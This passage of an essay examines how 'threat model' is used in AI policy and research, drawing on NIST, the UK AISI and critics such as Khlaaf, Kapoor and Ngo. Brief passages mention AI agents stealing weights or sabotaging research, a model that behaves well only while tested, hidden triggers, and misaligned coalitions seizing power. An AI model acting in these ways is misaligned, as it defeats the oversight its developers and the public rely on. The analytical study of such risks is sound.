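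The US government appears to have used a third term, "threat profile". In January 2025 NIST issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidelines for developers whose models could be used for harm as well as good. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), in its comments on the draft, refers to "the threat profile considerations". The term suggests a description of an actor, which would be closer to the security sense. But the Center asked NIST to give more prominence in these considerations to people who mean no harm. It expected a significant share of misuse cases to be accidents, such as a researcher following a model's instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. If NIST agreed, its threat profiles would include people who would not normally be called threat actors, and "misuse" would no longer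 imply intent to harm.

### Ambiguous wording and misled readers

The surrounding words usually show which sense of "threat model" a writer means. AISI's readers can tell from "threat actors" that one threat model concerns criminals, and from "loss of control" that another concerns AI systems. The meaning of "our threat modelling" in the resilience chapter is less clear, because the sentence supports more than one reading. Outsiders also can't check the phrase against the threat models themselves, because AISI withholds part of its methods as sensitive.

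The wording alone cannot show that anyone was misled. A minister who took all of AISI's threat models to be profiles of attackers would be roughly right about criminal misuse and wrong about some of the societal risks, but the agenda doesn't show how ministers read it. The EU glossary treats the phrase as one that could confuse readers, but doesn't show that it had. Evidence of confusion would have to come from readers, for example a consultation response that answers a question about loss of control with a plan for stopping hackers, or an experiment in which security engineers and alignment researchers read the same paragraph and describe what they expect AISI to produce.

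## What critics object to, and the replies

Very few critics object to the phrase "threat model". Heidy Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, comes closest by arguing that threat modelling is the wrong method for studying harm that an AI system causes. Some other critics like the phrase, and complain that claims about AI risk lack a proper threat model. The loudest public objections, to talk of human extinction and to AISI's change of name, are about what governments should worry about and don't depend on the phrase.

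### Engineering terms that change meaning

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that threat modelling is unsuited to measuring the harm that an AI system does to others. Security engineers use threat modelling to protect a system from hostile surroundings, whereas safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, such as people or the natural environment.

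Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, and a threat as an event that could compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A threat can also be a kind of hazard, because an attacker who takes over a system may use it to hurt someone. Khlaaf therefore accepts threat modelling as one part of a larger safety assessment. The paper directly criticises proposals to pay people for finding harmful AI behaviour and to rank the findings with scoring schemes from computer security. Khlaaf says these scores are subjective and rate single vulnerabilities rather than the design.

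Khlaaf published this in March 2023, seven months before the UK discussion paper, and was not writing about AI takeover. The argument still applies fairly well to the scenario sense, because the discussion paper's "threat model" describes harm by AI systems to the world, which in Khlaaf's terms is a matter of hazards. It applies less well to AISI's control team, which studies AI agents that might steal weights or sabotage research inside a developer. This is harm by the system if "the system" means the agent, but if it means the company, it is harm to the system, for which threat modelling is the usual method. None of the critics discusses this case, but it suggests that whether harm is by or to the system depends on what the analyst counts as the system.

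Khlaaf proposes that assessors first state the conditions in which an AI system is meant to operate, as makers of self-driving cars do. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. Without such limits, Khlaaf argues, nobody can assess a general-purpose model, because it has too many uses and so too many risks. Stating these conditions would restore the bounded system that alignment researchers dropped when they borrowed the term "threat model".

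In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) accept Khlaaf's distinction but use "threat model" for both safety and security. Security work mostly uses an "adversarial" threat model, in which an attacker causes harm, while safety work has often used a "non-adversarial" one, in which harm comes from accidents. Qi, Huang and colleagues mainly argue that anyone managing AI risk should explicitly cover both. If academics ask for "AI safety" rules and mean to include security without saying so, policymakers who are used to separating the two may leave security out.

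Qi and colleagues also explain why the kind of threat model matters. Accidents happen at fairly stable rates, so engineers can estimate their probability from past data. Attackers look for the weakest point, so a fault that would occur by chance once in a million times might occur whenever an attacker wants it to. Qi and colleagues do not apply this distinction to alignment researchers' stories, but it is relevant there too. Carlsmith estimates the probability of catastrophe by multiplying six probabilities, while AISI's control team assumes that an agent may be hostile and tests whether the defences hold. A reader who sees only the term "threat model" cannot tell whether to expect an estimate or a worst case.

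Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate safety from security by intent instead of direction. They compare AI to a message that Alice sends to Bob. Random noise may corrupt the message, but a checksum, a number computed from the text, will reveal the damage. A forger who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice also needs a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues assign accidental harm to safety and deliberate attack to security, and want people to manage the two together because each kind of failure can cause the other. They count misaligned goals as a safety problem. However, a model that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over is more like the forger than the noise. This is a reason for alignment researchers to borrow from security, though Lin and colleagues do not give it.

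In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York describe a similar change in the word "safety" without calling it a mistake. They take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen, horizontally to new kinds of harm and vertically to milder ones. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression among children, but came to include adults at work (horizontal) and single or unintended acts (vertical). In safety science, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. Writers on AI have extended the term to cover systemic injustice, existential risk and damage to emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli's evidence includes the range of harms in the UK discussion paper.

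Fearnley and Habli do not list "threat model" among their examples, but the term has clearly crept horizontally, from attacks on a computer system to global catastrophe and perhaps, in AISI's agenda, to job losses. Vertical creep, towards milder harms, is harder to find, since alignment researchers first moved the term towards harms much worse than a stolen file. The comparison is also loose because "threat model" names an analysis, not a harm, so using it more widely does not by itself lower the bar for what counts as harmful.

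Their account also contains the best reply to people who want the old meanings back, which is that the meaning of "safety" has broadened partly because AI can do harm that older machines could not, and that a broad word leads people to specify which harms they mean. The meaning of "security" has broadened too. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the meaning of "AI security" has "shifted dramatically" over the past decade and now includes using information-security techniques to contain AI agents that may be malicious. By that definition, the control team's threat models are part of security. But a broad word helps only if writers specify what they mean, and the UK government did not do so for "threat model" in 2023. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) describes the problem in the Chinese language, where computer scientists have long used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.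 It cites AISI's change of name as evidence that the two English words are not interchangeable.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a harsher charge than Khlaaf's earlier one. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning replacing established safety methods and terms with vague ones that make it easier to rush AI into military use. They single out the terms "safety", "safety cases" and "red-teaming". In computer security, for example, red-teaming means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but in AI it has come to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful.

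Their main example is the safety case. In older fields such as nuclear power, they write, elected representatives, regulators and experts decide how much risk the public will accept, and engineers express this as a threshold. At the strictest of four standard levels, a safety function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The safety case then argues that a particular system meets the threshold in its setting. They say that Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order by using a safety case to produce a target. They also complain that claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe" come without numbers or definitions. Officials could then approve a system with only "a veneer of safety" because the terms are familiar.

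This charge applies only partly to "threat model". A regulator can approve a reactor based on its safety case, but a threat model has no standard to pass, so borrowing that term probably gives less false reassurance than borrowing "safety case". The complaint about who decides still applies. OpenAI's capability thresholds, for example, come from threat models that an internal group approves. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably object to a company setting its own tolerance for risk, whatever it called the analysis.

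### Claims that lack a threat model

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, want more of the security sense. One of them is Arvind Narayanan, who was on the discussion paper's review panel. They examined the fear that people will misuse open models, whose weights are widely available. In their view, the important quantity is marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. They based their method on threat modelling in computer security:

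1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, describes the first step as "clearly specifying the threat model". In that sense, a threat model is only the start of an argument about risk.

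Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their view, none of the six shows on its own that open models increase the risk to society, though the gaps do not make the studies wrong.

The method can support either concern or reassurance, as their own two worked examples show. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can adapt an open model to depict a specific person and run it on a laptop, beyond the reach of any developer's safeguards.

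The first of these judgements was made in February 2024 on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have improved a great deal since. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that AISI has documented frontier models completing cyber-security tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience. That does not show how much open models in particular add, but it means the analysis needs to be redone.

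In the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio's group accepted that attention to marginal risk keeps safeguards in proportion, but replied that many small increases can add up to a large one. For example, if each new model raises the total risk by 5%, the risk doubles after about fifteen releases, even though no single release looks alarming. The report therefore recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of risk before they make comparisons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because people may later retrain the model and weaken its protections. It also reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools.

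The clearest demand for threat models in policy concerns biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urges policymakers to work towards "more precise and accurate threat models" of how AI adds to the risk of physical harm, along with well-controlled experiments. Its authors include Kapoor, Bommasani and Sara Hooker, another of the UK discussion paper's reviewers. At least two reviewers of the UK paper were therefore soon asking for threat models themselves, though more exact ones than the one it contained.

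*How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a similar complaint about research. It begins by saying that work on the safety, privacy and security of language models "needs better threat models". It says too many researchers study attackers who use advanced optimisation to find the worst possible input, and too few study people who persuade a model over several messages. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, finds "an inordinate amount of confusion" among practitioners about threat modelling and AI. It begins by asking whether an organisation trains its own model, runs someone else's or calls one over the internet, which is a version of Shostack's opening question about what the team is working on. Neither source criticises governments or mentions the scenario sense.

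Alignment researchers answer the demand for evidence by arguing that people need a scenario before they can decide what evidence to collect. Shah made this argument about research in 2021, and the Frontier Model Forum makes it about tests of dangerous capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues leave room for this reply by setting aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" and conceding that their method cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of yet.

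Comparing AI with existing tools would also be difficult for takeover, because nothing before AI provides an obvious baseline, though this point is not in their paper. But the first and last of their steps need no baseline, so someone writing a takeover story can still say who acts, with what resources and on what assumptions. Byrnes comes close to doing so with his six numbered assumptions.

### Whose harm and which actors

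Emily Bender and Alex Hanna object to the subject matter. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (*Scientific American*, 12 August 2023), which the discussion paper cites, they argue that AI companies use frightening terms such as "existential risk" to draw regulators towards "imaginary scenarios" and away from wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing. They never mention "threat model", but they accept the word "threat", since they call these present harms "the real threat of artificial intelligence".

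The objection does apply to the discussion paper's one use of the phrase, which refers to just such a scenario. But it would apply equally if the drafters had written "scenario", as they do later in the same passage. Bender and Hanna's article also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls and denied that they could reason, which is hard to reconcile with the results AISI has since reported. Their point about attention does not depend on that claim, because a very capable AI system can still contribute to a wrongful arrest. Bender was still making that point in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted her on "unsubstantiated claims of power".

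The argument over AISI's change of name in February 2025 was also about which subjects the institute should cover. In a letter to a select committee chair (UK Parliament, 2025), Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the word "security" was meant to reflect a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud, and that AISI would not work on "bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told Fortune (2025) that this risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

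The government replied that little had changed. Kyle told the UK Parliament that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told UKAuthority much the same. That is hard to reconcile with the discussion paper, which gave societal harms, including bias, a separate heading, or with AISI's February 2024 statement that societal impacts were one of its areas of risk.

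Other critics disagreed about how AISI had narrowed its work. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) treats the new name as one sign of a retreat from checking for catastrophic risk before companies release their models, which is almost the opposite of Bender and Hanna's worry. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) argued that AISI was still too concerned with risk and should have become an "AI Solutions Institute". Khlaaf, in a statement for AI Now, welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine military uses of AI, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security".

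AISI's research agenda, published three months later, gives the government some support. It still covered loss of control, which worries the first of these critics, and disruption to jobs, which involves no attacker. The change of name may have affected AISI's work on bias, but it did not restrict "threat model" to attackers. The agenda used the phrase for a wider range of harms than the earlier documents had.

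Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI, objects from within the alignment field to how people sort threat models. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, a person who misuses one will mostly tell it to pursue a goal on its own, and what follows will look much as it would if the system had chosen the goal itself. Many of the same defences also apply in both cases. For example, detecting a model that has secretly changed its behaviour is much like detecting one with a hidden trigger that an attacker planted.

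Ngo thinks the usual categories hide how powerful the actor is, which matters more for governance. States have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Yet people usually treat these weapons as a problem of terrorists with open models, and conclude that developers should keep weights closed. Ngo suggests that if states are the main worry, open models might even help, because defenders could use them. An article in Time similarly complains that efforts against biological weapons focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist".

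Ngo uses "threat model" throughout the talk and does not object to the phrase. Ngo's remedy is a single category, the misaligned coalition, for any group of humans and AIs, small or large, that tries to grab power illegitimately. Ngo claims that defenders mostly don't need to know whether humans or AIs are in charge of such a group, which is doubtful. That may be true for monitoring and containment, but a court would need to know, and so would an official deciding whether to arrest someone or shut down a server. Ngo does not discuss those cases.
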